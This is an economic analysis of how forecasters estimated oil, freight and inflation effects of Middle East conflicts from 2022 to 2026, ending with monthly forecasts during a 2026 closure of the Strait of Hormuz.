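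In December 2022 the FAO expected the world to spend a record $1.94 trillion on food imports that year, $180 billion more than in 2021. Higher prices accounted for $157 billion of the increase. Sub-Saharan Africa was expected to spend $4.8 billion more and receive less food. Low-income countries were expected to spend the same as in 2021 but receive up to 10 per cent less food. A stable world import bill or a fall in world prices can hide such shortfalls.

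Shop prices can keep rising after the world price starts to fall, because importers pay prices set in contracts signed months earlier and changes in their costs reach consumers slowly. Poor countries also had to pay more, again in dollars, for fuel and fertiliser. The FAO put the world's bill for imported farm inputs at $424 billion in 2022, up 48 per cent. Low-income countries have less room than rich ones to switch to cheaper foods when prices rise, because staples already make up 46 per cent of their food imports by value, compared with 19 per cent in rich countries.

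## Attacks on Red Sea shipping and the twelve-day Iran war, 2023–2025

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel went to war in Gaza. Neither territory exports much energy, so commodity forecasters mainly worried that the fighting would reach the Gulf. Over the next two years it spread to the shipping lanes of the Red Sea and then, in June 2025, to Iran. Both times analysts published alarming figures, but the effect on prices in distant countries was small or brief.

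### The World Bank's scenarios of October 2023

By late October oil had risen about 6 per cent, to around $90 a barrel. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2023) assumed that the war would stay contained and forecast that Brent would average $90 in the fourth quarter and $81 in 2024. It also included three scenarios for a wider war, each based on a past loss of supply.

| Scenario | Precedent | Supply lost (million barrels a day) | Initial price | Implied elasticity |
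|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Libya, 2011 | 0.5 to 2 | $93 to $102 | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Medium | Iraq, 2003 | 3 to 5 | $109 to $121 | 0.14 |
| Large | Arab embargo, 1973 | 6 to 8 | $140 to $157 | 0.11 |

The last column divides the share of supply lost by the percentage rise in price. For the medium scenario, the Bank used the structural VAR of Caldara and colleagues, and 0.14 is that model's demand elasticity alone. The Bank therefore either ignored extra output from other producers or had already subtracted it from the loss. This matters because the Bank put the world's spare capacity at over 5 million barrels a day, enough to replace the whole medium loss if producers could export the oil. For the other two scenarios, it relied on price movements during a few past crises, which include any effect of traders' fear at the time.

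No Gulf producer lost output, and Brent averaged about $81 in 2024, as the baseline had forecast. A no-change forecast of $90 would have been about $9 too high. None of the three scenarios happened. The Bank had given them no probabilities, although it put the escalation in the headline of its press release, *Conflict in Middle East Could Bring 'Dual Shock' to Global Commodity Markets* (2023).

The Bank also based its worst case on the 1973 embargo, which had removed about 7.5 per cent of world supply. It therefore assumed a loss of at most 8 million barrels a day, although some 20 million barrels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz. The loss in 2026 was almost twice as large as this worst case.

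### How a longer voyage raises prices

In November 2023 the Houthis began attacking merchant ships near the southern entrance to the Red Sea, which leads to the Suez Canal. Transits through the Red Sea fell by two-thirds (Brockhaus, Hinz and Serfaty, *Navigating Shocks*, 2026). Most container lines rerouted around the Cape of Good Hope, which added eight days and half a million dollars in fuel costs to a voyage from Shanghai to Rotterdam (Financial Investigator, *JP Morgan AM*, 2024).

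Insurance costs help explain why ships took the detour. In early 2024, war-risk cover for the southern Red Sea cost up to about 1 per cent of a ship's value per passage, compared with less than 0.1 per cent before the attacks. For a $100 million container ship, that was as much as $1 million per passage. The detour also avoided the canal toll.

About 30 per cent of container trade used the Suez Canal, and the detour lengthened those voyages by roughly 30 per cent, so the same cargo needed about 9 per cent more ship time. J.P. Morgan also estimated the loss of effective container capacity at 9 per cent. Yet by late January the price of a booking from Asia to Europe had risen nearly fivefold. Exporters will pay a lot to avoid leaving goods on the dock because freight costs little compared with the value of the goods. If a container holds $100,000 of clothing, raising the freight bill from $1,500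 to $6,000 adds only 4.5 per cent to its cost.

The increase in shipping rates takes time to reach shop prices. Many importers ship under contracts that fix the rate for months, and most of the retailers that J.P. Morgan's analysts followed had locked in their rates until at least mid-2024. Goods shipped at the higher rate then pass through warehouses and, if they are parts, through factories.

### The IMF's estimate of pass-through

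Many forecasters in 2024 started from the finding by Carrière-Swallow, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *How Soaring Shipping Costs Raise Prices Around the World*, that inflation rises by about 0.7 percentage points when freight rates double. The effect peaks after a year and lasts up to 18 months.

Their working paper, *Shipping Costs and Inflation* (2022), explains the method. They took monthly data for 46 countries from 1992 to 2021 and measured shipping costs with the Baltic Dry Index, the average price of carrying dry bulk cargoes. For each horizon *k*, from 0 to 18 months, they ran a separate regression:

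inflation *k* months later = country constant + *b*(*k*) × percentage change in freight rates this month + controls

The controls include past inflation, oil and food prices, and how far output is from its normal level. Without them, if a world boom raised both freight rates and consumer prices, the rise in consumer prices would look like an effect of freight rates. At twelve months *b* is 0.0067, so a typical large monthly move in the index, 21.8 per cent, adds 0.15 percentage points to inflation, and a doubling adds 0.67. In a wider sample of 143 countries, the same move adds 0.2 points, implying about 0.9 for a doubling.

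Carrière-Swallow and colleagues also tested whether higher freight rates caused consumer prices to rise. Ships accidentally blocked the Suez Canal in 2004, 2006 and 2021, so the rise in freight rates that followed had nothing to do with demand. Using only the variation linked to these accidents, they again found a significant effect on consumer prices. But the blockages lasted between one and six days, so they are weak evidence for the effects of a disruption lasting many months.

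A larger problem is that the index covers the wrong ships. Veetil and Vemmarath (2026) point out in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* that tankers kept using the Red Sea after the container lines had left. The biggest freight increases were for containers. Higher bulk rates raise the cost of grain and fuel, while higher container rates mostly affect manufactured goods. Bulk and container rates have moved closely together since 2016, but that period includes the pandemic, when both soared. Rusticelli and MacLeod (2025) later estimated the effect of container rates for the OECD and found a smaller pass-through once they excluded imported commodities.

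Other evidence suggests a larger effect. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Supply Chain Shocks*, Känzig and Raghavan (2025) used 139 groundings, storms and other disruptions at the Suez and Panama canals since 1970, excluding events linked to Middle East tensions. They estimate that a 10 per cent rise in freight rates, also measured by the Baltic Dry Index, increases American consumer prices by 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. If the effect scales proportionally, a doubling of freight rates would raise prices by 2 to 3 per cent, at least three times the IMF figure.

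### The inflation forecasts of early 2024

Forecasters disagreed about how much the Red Sea attacks would add to inflation, and most of their estimates were conditional. Oxford Economics' *Red Sea shipping attacks add to inflation risks* (2024) assumed in its main forecast that the disruption would be short, and gave a higher figure in case it lasted. By February, the firm's *Eurozone* (2024) forecast a smaller effect, mostly in the second half of the year. The OECD's *Growth continuing at a modest pace through 2025* estimated the effect of a lasting doubling of shipping costs. According to MNI's *Goldman Red Sea shipping disruptions imply modest upside to global inflation*, Goldman Sachs based its estimate on sea freight's small share of the cost of goods, about 0.7 per cent.

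| Forecaster | Measure and condition | Added inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics, 9 January | Annual inflation by end of 2024, if freight costs stayed doubled for months | 0.7 |
| Oxford Economics, 1 February | Euro area inflation, peak in 2024 | 0.3 |
| J.P. Morgan | World core goods, first half of 2024, if freight rates stayed high | 0.7 |
| OECD, February | OECD inflation a year after a lasting doubling | 0.4 |
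| Goldman Sachs, in MNI | World core inflation in 2024 | 0.1 |

The consultancy Fathom gave the highest estimate, Refinitiv reported, saying that the disruption could add as much as five percentage points to euro area inflation if it escalated. Using the IMF's coefficient, freight rates would have to rise by about 750 per cent to increase inflation that much.

Euro area inflation fell instead, from 2.8 per cent in January to 2.4 per cent in March, and durable goods pulled the core rate down (DWS, *March inflation data does not put ECB under pressure*). In May the European Commission said the impact had been milder than expected and cut its 2024 inflation forecast from 2.7 to 2.5 per cent (The Irish Times, *Euro zone inflation to fall faster than expected, EU says*, 2024). Inflation averaged 2.4 per cent for the year. In manufactured goods, where an effect should have been clearest, it fell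 from 2 per cent in January to about 0.5 per cent in December.

Lower freight rates cannot explain this. The World Container Index, an average price for shipping a forty-foot container on the main routes, rose from about $1,500 in mid-December 2023 to nearly $4,000 in late January 2024. It eased in spring, then climbed to about $5,900 in July. For most of the year it was more than double its starting level, so the condition behind the 0.7-point forecast was broadly met. Manufactured goods make up about a quarter of the euro area's consumer basket, so shipping would have had to raise their prices by about 2.7 per cent to add 0.7 points through them alone. In that case, goods prices would have fallen by about 2 per cent over the year without the attacks. That is possible, since China was exporting cheap goods, but Goldman's small estimate fits the data much more easily.

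The ECB (2024) had given good reasons in March to expect a limited effect. The world's fleet had grown while demand for goods was weak, so shipping lines had spare vessels for the longer route. Ports were no more congested than before, and manufacturers held large stocks. In June, ECB staff found "only negligible impacts" on goods inflation, according to MNI's *ECB Not Currently Concerned About Core Goods Re-acceleration* (2024). J.P. Morgan had also noted the surplus of ships, but as a reason for rates to fall once the attacks ended. It also expected the effect on consumers to peak too early, by June. On the IMF's estimates, a freight shock in December should have its peak effect the following December.

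Trade volumes also recovered quickly. Brockhaus and colleagues compared sea trade between pairs of countries that depend on Suez with trade between pairs that do not. Trade between the Suez-dependent pairs fell by more than 10 per cent relative to the others, then recovered within months as carriers reorganised their routes.

Egypt suffered the most obvious spillover, which inflation forecasts for rich countries could not capture. Suez Canal tolls fell from $10.3 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024, depriving the country of foreign currency it needed for wheat and fuel. In the model of Brockhaus and colleagues, a permanent closure of the Red Sea route lowers Egypt's real income by 3 per cent and that of each large trading economy by less than 0.02 per cent.

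### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. As the fighting spread, banks forecast oil prices under different scenarios. J.P. Morgan warned that oil could reach $120 to $130 a barrel if the Strait of Hormuz closed. Barclays expected $85 if Iran's exports halved and more than $100 in a wider regional war, according to investingLive. Goldman Sachs estimated that Brent would peak at $110 if flows through the strait halved for a month and then stayed 10 per cent lower for the next eleven months (Cyprus Mail's *Goldman Sachs warns of oil price surge on Strait of Hormuz risks* (2025)).

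Goldman's forecast peak was 69 per cent above the early June price of about $65. Halving the flow would have removed about a tenth of world supply, so the implied elasticity is roughly 0.14, the same as in the World Bank's medium scenario. The banks' price warnings were therefore fairly conventional, and the main uncertainty was whether any oil would stop flowing.

Iran did not close the strait. Brent reached the low $80s, then fell 7 per cent on 23 June, when Iran answered the American strikes by firing at an air base in Qatar and left energy sites alone. It fell another 6 per cent the next day, when a ceasefire began, and closed at about $67, below its price just before the war. Goldman Sachs' *How will the Iran conflict impact oil prices* attributes the quick reversal to growing confidence that supply was safe.

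Oil prices also give a rough idea of how likely traders thought a closure was. Goldman put the risk premium at $10. If oil was worth $65 without a disruption and $110 with one, that premium implies a 22 per cent chance. Using J.P. Morgan's disruption price of $120 to $130 lowers it to 15 to 18 per cent. Goldman also quoted prediction markets, which gave a 52 per cent chance that Iran would close the strait in 2025, but warned that trading was thin. Iran did not close it, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast. A 20 per cent forecast would have scored 0.04. The two kinds of probability are not fully comparable, because a brief closure could settle a bet without pushing oil to $110.

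Goldman's main forecast was much lower. On 13 June, Goldman still expected Brent at $59 a barrel in the fourth quarter, assuming no loss of supply, according to S&P Global. Brent turned out to be about $64, so the forecast was about $5 too low. Assuming that the price would stay at its level from the day before the war, $69, would have given a forecast about $5 too high. Using the 13 June close of $74 would have given one about $10 too high.

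### Learning from a strait that stayed open

The $130 forecast applied only if the strait closed. Readers who remember it as a failure will trust the next forecast less, and they may then lower their estimate of the danger for the wrong reason.

The exchanges of fire between Iran and Israel in April and October 2024 and the war of June 2025 all passed without a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. This justified only a small cut in the estimated risk of closure. Suppose a forecaster had thought it equally likely that each such crisis had a 20 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of closing the strait, an average of 12.5 per cent. Three crises without a closure had a 51 per cent chance under the first view and an 86 per cent chance under the second, so Bayes' rule cuts the weight on the first view from 50 to 37 per cent. The average falls only to 10.6 per cent. The calculation also treats every crisis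 as alike, although Iran had particular reasons for restraint in 2025, since it exported its own oil through the strait and the war was short.

The way shipping adjusted to the Red Sea closure was a poor guide to the effects of closing Hormuz, because ships can avoid the Red Sea by sailing around Africa, but tankers have no other sea route out of the Gulf. In Veetil and Vemmarath's model of trade between 87 economies, closing Hormuz alone removes production worth about 2.8 per cent of world GDP, if the pipelines that bypass it are not counted. Also closing the Suez Canal and the southern entrance to the Red Sea raises the loss only to about 3 per cent. These figures are for severe, lasting closures without reserves or price adjustment, and Veetil and Vemmarath do not present them as forecasts.

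Some commentators came close to believing that Iran would never close the strait. A headline that investingLive listed in June 2025 gave "basically zero chance" that Iran could do so. S&P Global's analysts wrote that earlier exchanges between Iran and Israel had caused price spikes that faded once supply proved safe, and Goldman drew a similar lesson from history. Both observations were accurate, but they were based on crises in which oil had kept flowing.

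The evidence that this experience shaped later forecasts is circumstantial. When the Strait of Hormuz shut in 2026, Goldman at first raised its second-quarter forecast for Brent by only $10, to $76 (EnergyNow (2026)). The small increase suggests that Goldman expected a short disruption, but it had also been forecasting an oil surplus, which would keep prices low whether or not it was complacent about Hormuz. In the same round of forecasts, J.P. Morgan warned that a continued closure would shut down supply from Iraq and Kuwait within days.

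## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz: oil prices and growth

Within days of the first strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, almost no oil was leaving the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, which had stayed open in every earlier crisis. Tankers stayed away at first mainly because their owners were renegotiating insurance, and later because of the danger of attack. Forecasters had to estimate the effects of this unprecedented closure, then of a reopening in June, and then of a second disruption during which most of the oil gradually began to get through.

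### Brent from February to December

News reports usually quote the price of Brent futures for delivery in the next month or two. The EIA forecasts the spot price, which buyers pay for a cargo they can load almost at once. Just before the war the two were nearly equal, with futures at about $72 and spot at $71. By 9 March futures had closed at $94 and the spot price was $104, according to Mansfield Energy's *EIA Raises Brent Price Forecast Amid Middle East Conflict and Shipping Disruptions* (2026).

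Political statements moved prices as fast as attacks did. American crude fell from near $120 a barrel on 9 March to about $83 a day later, after President Trump said that the war was practically over, according to Argus' *EIA expects WTI to average nearly $85/bl in 2Q* (2026). Brent still ended March at about $118. Its gain of $46, or 65 per cent, was its largest monthly rise ever, according to the World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging*. The spot price peaked at $138 on 7 April, around the time of a temporary ceasefire. The United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April.

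Trump called off further strikes on 11 June. Four days later oil fell sharply when the United States and Iran agreed to end hostilities and reopen the strait, according to Swagath's *Brent crude falls after US and Iran agree on Strait of Hormuz deal* (2026). The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June, and the blockade ended the next day. By 24 June stranded tankers were leaving the Gulf, and Brent futures closed that day at $73.74, according to AsiaOne's *Brent settles at lowest since before start of Iran war* (2026). Futures were near $72 on 1 July. The spot price touched $69 the next day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions*, so oil was briefly cheaper than before the war.

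The calm lasted less than a month. Attacks on tankers resumed, and Washington reimposed the blockade on 14 July. In September attacks stopped the Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea, which had been carrying more than 5 million barrels a day around the strait. The spot price reached $131 on 15 September, and the pipeline was partly working a week later. EconoTimes' *December Brent Posts Highest Close Since April Amid Oman Tanker Attack* (2026) reports that the December futures contract closed at $117.64 on 30 October, its last day of trading and the highest close since April. The more heavily traded January contract closed at $113.43, according to the same article. Brent lost almost 19 per cent in November because Gulf producers kept exporting through the attacks, as AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026) explains. It closed at $95.43 on 2 December, after several tankers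 struck mines in the strait, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026).

### The Dallas Fed's three closures

In their March scenarios, Kilian and colleagues at the Dallas Fed estimated effects on both oil prices and world growth. They assumed that a closure from the second quarter would remove nearly 20 per cent of world oil supply, and they started with American crude at $60 a barrel, its average in the months before the war. The growth figures are changes in percentage points.

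| | Closed for one quarter | Two quarters | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, second quarter | $98 | $98 | $98 |
| Oil, third quarter | $68 | $115 | $115 |
| Oil, fourth quarter | $67 | $76 | $132 |
| Growth, second quarter (annualised) | −2.9 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Growth, third quarter (annualised) | +2.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Growth, fourth quarter (annualised) | +0.1 | +2.7 | −1.1 |
| Growth over the year to the fourth quarter | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

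An annualised figure shows what a quarter's change would amount to if it continued for a year, so a fall of 2.9 points takes about 0.7 per cent off world output in that quarter. Output recovers most of this loss when oil shipments resume, so a two-quarter closure lowers growth over the year hardly more than a one-quarter closure. A three-quarter closure looks much worse because the strait is still closed when the year ends and the rebound falls in 2027.

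The model's estimate also depends heavily on the size of the shortfall. A 10 per cent shortfall lowers second-quarter growth by 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 points for a 20 per cent shortfall.

The actual disruption followed none of the three paths. The strait was effectively shut for about three and a half months, traffic recovered for a few weeks, and the strait was then partly blocked while increasing amounts of oil left by pipeline, in convoys or through transfers between ships off Oman. The loss was also smaller than the model assumed. The EIA estimates that Gulf producers shut in 10.9 million barrels a day of crude at the May peak, about 10 per cent of world oil supply. Estimates that include other oil products reach 14 or 15 per cent.

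The price forecast for the second quarter was nevertheless good. The model's $98 was about 51 per cent above the late-February price of American crude, while spot Brent averaged about $103, 45 per cent above its pre-war level. The model reached roughly the right price with too large a loss of supply, so it understated how strongly prices respond to a given loss. For the third quarter, it forecast $68 or $115, depending on whether the strait had reopened. Based on the EIA's monthly figures, Brent averaged between $91 and $99 that quarter because the strait was only partly open.

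Kilian and colleagues also changed their model within weeks. Their working paper of 6 April kept the starting price at $60 and the loss at 20 per cent, but a three-quarter closure now took oil to $167 instead of $132. The new version raised the chance that a closed strait would stay closed for another quarter from 58 to 67 per cent. This probably explains part of the increase, because a longer expected closure makes stored oil more valuable. Later in April the Dallas Fed allowed for exports through ports outside the Gulf. In that projection, American crude peaked at only $94 after a one-quarter closure but stayed above $80 for the rest of the year.

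Before the war, the Dallas Fed had examined a scenario in which the strait closed in December 2025 and American crude peaked at $100 a barrel. In March 2026, the first month of the real closure, American crude averaged $91. The scenario was right about the closure and nearly right about its first price effects, but it assumed that traders would expect a short closure, so its prices eased soon afterwards.

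### Who would lose growth

The Dallas Fed's estimate of the effect on American growth changed far more than its price forecasts did. In March Kilian and colleagues argued that this effect would be similar to the effect on world growth. The United States exports about as much oil as it imports, so its net oil trade is close to zero, as the world's must be, and a global model seemed a reasonable guide to the American economy. Trucking Dive, a trade publication, reported the global figure of 2.9 percentage points as the slowdown in the United States.

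By June the same economists, Kilian, Plante and Richter, had a model with two economies, the United States and the rest of the world. In *U.S. economy less vulnerable to geopolitical oil price shocks*, they found that losing 15 per cent of the world's oil lowers annualised growth by 0.3 percentage points in the United States and 1.7 points elsewhere. In 1980 the same loss would have lowered U.S. growth by 5.6 points.

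Americans spent nearly 8 per cent of GDP on oil products in 1980 and about 3 per cent in 2024, and over that time the country went from a large net importer of oil to a small net exporter. To see which change mattered more, Kilian and colleagues put the 1980 values back into the model. With the old spending share, the American loss rises from 0.3 to 0.7 points. With the old trade balance, it rises to 1.3. With both, it rises to 5.1, three times what the loss would be if the two effects simply added together.

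GDP consists of the non-oil economy plus net income from oil. A rise in oil prices does more harm to the non-oil economy of a country that spends a lot on oil. If the country is a net exporter, higher income from oil sales partly offsets that harm, but an importer has no such income. A forecaster who adjusted only for lower oil spending, or only for the shale boom, would have greatly underestimated how much better protected the American economy had become.

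The June figures also imply a loss for the world as a whole that is more than a third smaller than in March. If the United States is a quarter of the world economy, the June figures average about 1.35 points for a 15 per cent supply loss, compared with about 2.2 points when interpolating between the March results for 10 and 20 per cent. The revision also moved most of the damage outside the United States.

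Growth figures so far fit the June version better, although they are not enough to confirm it. The EIA cut its forecast for American growth in 2026 from 2.6 per cent in March to 2.0 in May, and since July has put it at 2.1, the same as in 2025. Its November outlook has world growth slowing from 3.5 to 3.1 per cent. The American downgrade of about half a point is larger than the June model would produce from a single bad quarter, but forecasters were also responding to other news between March and May. In *A Post Mortem on the 2026 Oil Shock* (2026), the asset manager Fulcrum similarly argues that the loss of supply was enormous in barrels but a modest burden on the world economy, which now needs less spending on oil, gas and coal for each unit of GDP than in the 1970s or even the 2010s. It reached this conclusion in June, four months before the highest monthly average price of the war.

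To estimate the effect on inflation, the April working paper converted each oil price path into a path for American petrol prices, based on crude's share of the pump price. It then used these paths in a structural VAR of petrol prices, inflation and household expectations. Closures of one, two and three quarters raised consumer price inflation over the year to the fourth quarter by 0.35, 0.79 and 1.47 percentage points, and core inflation by 0.18, 0.31 and 0.49 points. These estimates exclude higher fertiliser, aluminium and shipping prices.

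The EIA's October figure for petrol allows a rough check. It puts the average price at $3.91 a gallon in 2026, up 26 per cent from $3.10 in 2025. Petrol makes up about 2 per cent of American consumer spending, so the rise adds about half a point to the price level before any knock-on effects. That is between the estimates for the one-quarter and two-quarter scenarios, and the strait's stop-start closure also falls roughly between those scenarios.

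### The argument over $200 oil

When the war began, analysts predicted that crude could reach $150 a barrel or even $200. Futures peaked at about $126 and averaged $101 up to 11 June, according to ARY News' *Oil Price Predictions Amid Global Tensions* (2026), a Reuters analysis. Around the end of May, Bob McNally, founder of the consultancy Rapidan Energy Group, said that traders were too relaxed and that shrinking inventories could take oil close to $200 in July or August, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Brent began July at about $70 and averaged $91 in August.

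Brooks (2026), in *Requiem for $200 Oil*, claims that ordinary economics had ruled out $200 from the start. He calculated in March that losing half the Gulf's exports would cut world supply by 10 per cent. If no extra supply comes from elsewhere and the elasticity of demand is 0.15, the middle of the academic estimates, the price rises by 10 ÷ 0.15, or 67 per cent. An American blockade of Iran raises the increase to 80 per cent, which implies a 12 per cent loss of world supply and takes the price from $70 to about $125.

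On a curved demand line, where the elasticity stays at 0.15 as the price rises, the price is multiplied by (1 − loss) raised to the power −1/0.15. A 10 per cent loss therefore multiplies the price by 0.9 to the power −6.67, or 2.02, a rise of 102 per cent.

| Share of world supply lost | Straight line | Constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $93 | $99 |
| 10% | $117 | $141 |
| 12% | $126 | $164 |
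| 15% | $140 | $207 |
| 20% | $163 | $310 |

These prices all start from $70 and use the same elasticity. A forecaster who expected a loss of 15 per cent, the figure that the Dallas Fed now uses for this war, and applied Brooks's elasticity along a constant-elasticity demand curve would have predicted $207. Brooks was right about the outcome, but his statement that the case for $200 "was never really there" holds only for smaller losses or a straight demand line.

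Monthly data allow a closer test. For each month, the table lists the EIA's estimate of lost Gulf crude output, the average spot price, and the price that Brooks's rule gives for that loss, starting from $71 and a world supply of 106 million barrels a day.

| Month in 2026 | Output lost (million barrels a day) | Price by the rule | Actual spot price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 7.5 | $104 | $103 |
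| April | 10.5 | $118 | $117 |
| May | 10.9 | $120 | $107 |
| August | 5.8 | $97 | $91 |
| September | 4.8 | $92 | $114 |
| October | 2.5 | $82 | $124 |

The rule is almost exact for two months, but by October its prediction is $42 too low. The price reaches its highest monthly average of the war when the loss is smallest.

Inventories best explain both results. In June the EIA expected the world to draw 6.3 million barrels a day from stocks over the second quarter. About 10.5 million barrels a day were missing, so consumers had to go without only about 4 million, or 4 per cent of supply. At an elasticity of 0.15, a shortage of that size would have raised the price by 27 per cent. The actual rise of 45 per cent implies an elasticity nearer 0.09. Brooks's rule therefore seems to have worked in spring because it overstated both the shortage and how much buyers cut back when prices rose, and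 the two errors cancelled out. They no longer did so in the autumn, after months of withdrawals had left buyers with much smaller stocks.

Policymakers saw the same danger in May. Lorie Logan, president of the Dallas Fed, said that world oil supply had fallen by about 13 million barrels a day and that buyers were covering most of the gap from inventories, which are finite, according to gCaptain's *Fed official says global energy demand may need to fall*. The IEA, the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization also warned about the pace of withdrawals. *The timing of the impending crude crisis* (2026), a May article by Brooks and Ben Harris for the Brookings Institution, discussed what would happen as reserves ran down. Three weeks later, in *Requiem*, Brooks dismissed inventories as an objection to his estimate.

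Government reserves were part of this cushion. By late November, during an agreed release of 172 million barrels, the American reserve held 270.5 million, its lowest level since August 1982. But the releases began in mid-March and took months to build up, so they cannot explain why futures did not rise much above $118 that month. Private stocks can explain this, since the World Bank found that global inventories dropped sharply in March.

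The effect of traders' expectations of peace is harder to judge. Reuters reported that Trump's repeated announcements of agreements had caught out traders who were betting on higher prices, until many stopped making large bets. Ilia Bouchouev of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Reuters that "everybody is bullish now, but nobody is long". Brooks replies that there were no peace talks in March and that oil still did not stay above $125. That is a fair point about negotiations, but traders can expect a short war without them. Oil fell by about a third in a day on 10 March because of a single remark by the president. Politis' *Why Iran's Oil Shock Didn't Trigger a Ukraine-Style Price Surge* reports that economists writing on the ECB's blog also gave the expectation of a quick end as one of three reasons, along with ample supply before the war and flexible demand in Asia.

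Switching to other suppliers spread the shortage more evenly without reducing it. South Korea lost much of its Saudi oil in April and replaced nearly all of it with crude from Canada and elsewhere. Brooks sees this as evidence that the market is resilient, and it did prevent shortages in one of the countries most exposed to the strait. But Korean buyers were outbidding others for Canadian oil, so prices rose in Europe and America. Only the pipelines and ports that carried Gulf oil around the strait added to world supply.

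China was the largest surprise, according to Reuters. By June its crude imports were the lowest in nearly a decade. The government had curbed fuel exports, petrochemical plants had cut production, and people were taking electric taxis instead of driving. Whether this supports Brooks's estimate of the elasticity depends on why demand fell. If Chinese buyers were responding to the price, it does. If the government was managing its stocks and exports for other reasons, the fall in demand was lucky, and no elasticity estimated from past data could have predicted it. Both probably played a part. The EIA says only that lower consumption, particularly in China, limited the effect on prices.

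Brooks's own forecasts also had trouble later in the year. On 8 September, Brooks (2026) estimated in *Will Oil Prices Spike Again?* that Gulf exports had recovered to 15 million barrels a day, which implied a Brent price of about $95, and he predicted that his peak of $125 would not return. A week later the spot price was $131. Futures stayed below $125, and in October Brooks defended them as the better measure, because futures are traded far more and the spot price had always fallen back towards them. It fell back again, to below $100 on 4 November. But the spot price had averaged $124 over a whole month, which is more than a brief distortion, and it is the price a refinery has to pay for a cargo it needs immediately.

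Brooks attributed the high October price mainly to fear, and some evidence supports this. Exports from the Gulf were only 10 per cent below normal by one tracker's count. Another tracker, Kpler, estimated shipments through and around the strait at more than 24 million barrels a day, above the pre-war 23.3 million (Ma 2026, *Energy markets are adapting to the Iran war as a 'forever conflict'*). The EIA gives more physical causes: stocks were still falling in the third quarter, attacks had left fewer tankers available, and freight rates had risen steeply.

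The price of diesel is the pessimists' best remaining argument, but it does not show that their forecasts of $200 crude were right. American drivers paid an average of $6.29 a gallon for diesel in September, according to the EIA, or $264 for a 42-gallon barrel. That price includes tax, refining and delivery, and American diesel had also been above $5.70 in June 2022, when crude cost about $120. The diesel price is more relevant to the fourth link, because hauliers and farmers buy diesel, and an economist who tracked only crude in September would have underestimated their costs. Scarce diesel also raised the price of crude, because refiners needed more crude to make the fuel.

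### How long each forecast lasted

The EIA published a new forecast every month. Its head, Tristan Abbey, explained in April in the agency's *Hormuz closure and related production outages are key drivers* (2026) that it had to assume how long the strait would stay shut before it could run its model. He added that a reopening would also be unprecedented. The table gives the EIA's forecasts of the average spot Brent price in 2026. The February figure comes from Oil & Energy's *Post-Iran Incursion Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), and the August figure from S&P Global's *US EIA raises Brent outlook to $87/b on Hormuz shipping constraints* (2026).

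| Published | Brent in 2026 | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| February | $58 | War began on 28 February |
| 10 March | $79 | Expected prices below $80 by the third quarter; the closure went on until June |
| 7 April | $96 | Assumed the conflict would end in April; the strait was still shut in May |
| 12 May | $95 | Assumed a reopening from late May; the strait was still shut in early June |
| 9 June | $95 | Assumed a closure into the summer; the two sides signed a deal on 17 June |
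| 7 July | $82 | Assumed the deal would hold; the blockade returned on 14 July |
| 11 August | $87 | Assumed severe limits through August; they lasted longer |
| 9 September | $91 | Attacks stopped the Saudi pipeline within a week |
| 6 October | $96 | Spot Brent averaged $124 that month, then fell below $100 on 4 November |
| 10 November | $97 | Iran stepped up its attacks on tankers |

From April to September, events upset five of the six forecasts within a month, and three of them within nine days. Nearly all the error came from the first link. The agency's estimates of lost output were much more accurate than its assumptions about when the loss would end.

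The April forecast of $96 for the year's average is almost identical to the November figure of $97, but it assumed the conflict would be over by the end of April. It predicted that oil would average $115 in the second quarter and under $90 in the fourth. Oil actually averaged about $103 in the second quarter, and it will average about $108 in the fourth if November and December prices are near $100, as the EIA expects. The two errors offset each other, so the April forecast looks nearly perfect if only the annual averages are compared.

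The no-change forecast was a strong competitor in March. On 9 March, the day before the agency published its $79 forecast, holding the futures price constant for the rest of the year would have given an annual average of about $89, and holding the spot price constant would have given about $97. In July, the EIA (2026) cut its third-quarter forecast from $101 to $74 because of the June deal. The actual average was between $91 and $99, so the old forecast was much closer. The revision was a reasonable response to the news and was still more accurate than assuming oil would stay near $70, but the EIA treated a two-week-old agreement as settled.

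Private forecasters had the same trouble. On 11 June the research firm Enverus predicted that Brent would average about $110 in the second half of the year, peak near $117 in the fourth quarter and stay above $100 until the third quarter of 2027, according to World Oil's *Enverus sees Brent above $100 through 2027 after Hormuz disruption* (2026). The firm argued that inventories would stay low whatever the diplomatic news. Within two weeks Brent was below $74 and the forecast looked far too high. By 30 October futures had closed at $117.64, within a dollar of the predicted peak, and the EIA's current forecast implies a second-half average of $100 to $104. That is much nearer to Enverus's $110 than to the roughly $73 implied by the EIA's July forecast. Enverus deserves only partial credit, because renewed attacks contributed as much to the rise as low stocks did. Its forecast that Brent would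 stay above $100 into 2027 had failed by late November.

The World Bank handled the uncertainty better than most because it published a range as well as a single figure. Its April baseline of $86 for 2026 assumed that the worst of the disruption would end in May. It expected an average between $95 and $115 if hostilities flared up again or the recovery of exports faltered. Both happened, and the year is heading for about $97. But the Bank did not say how likely the higher range was, so readers could not tell how seriously to take it.

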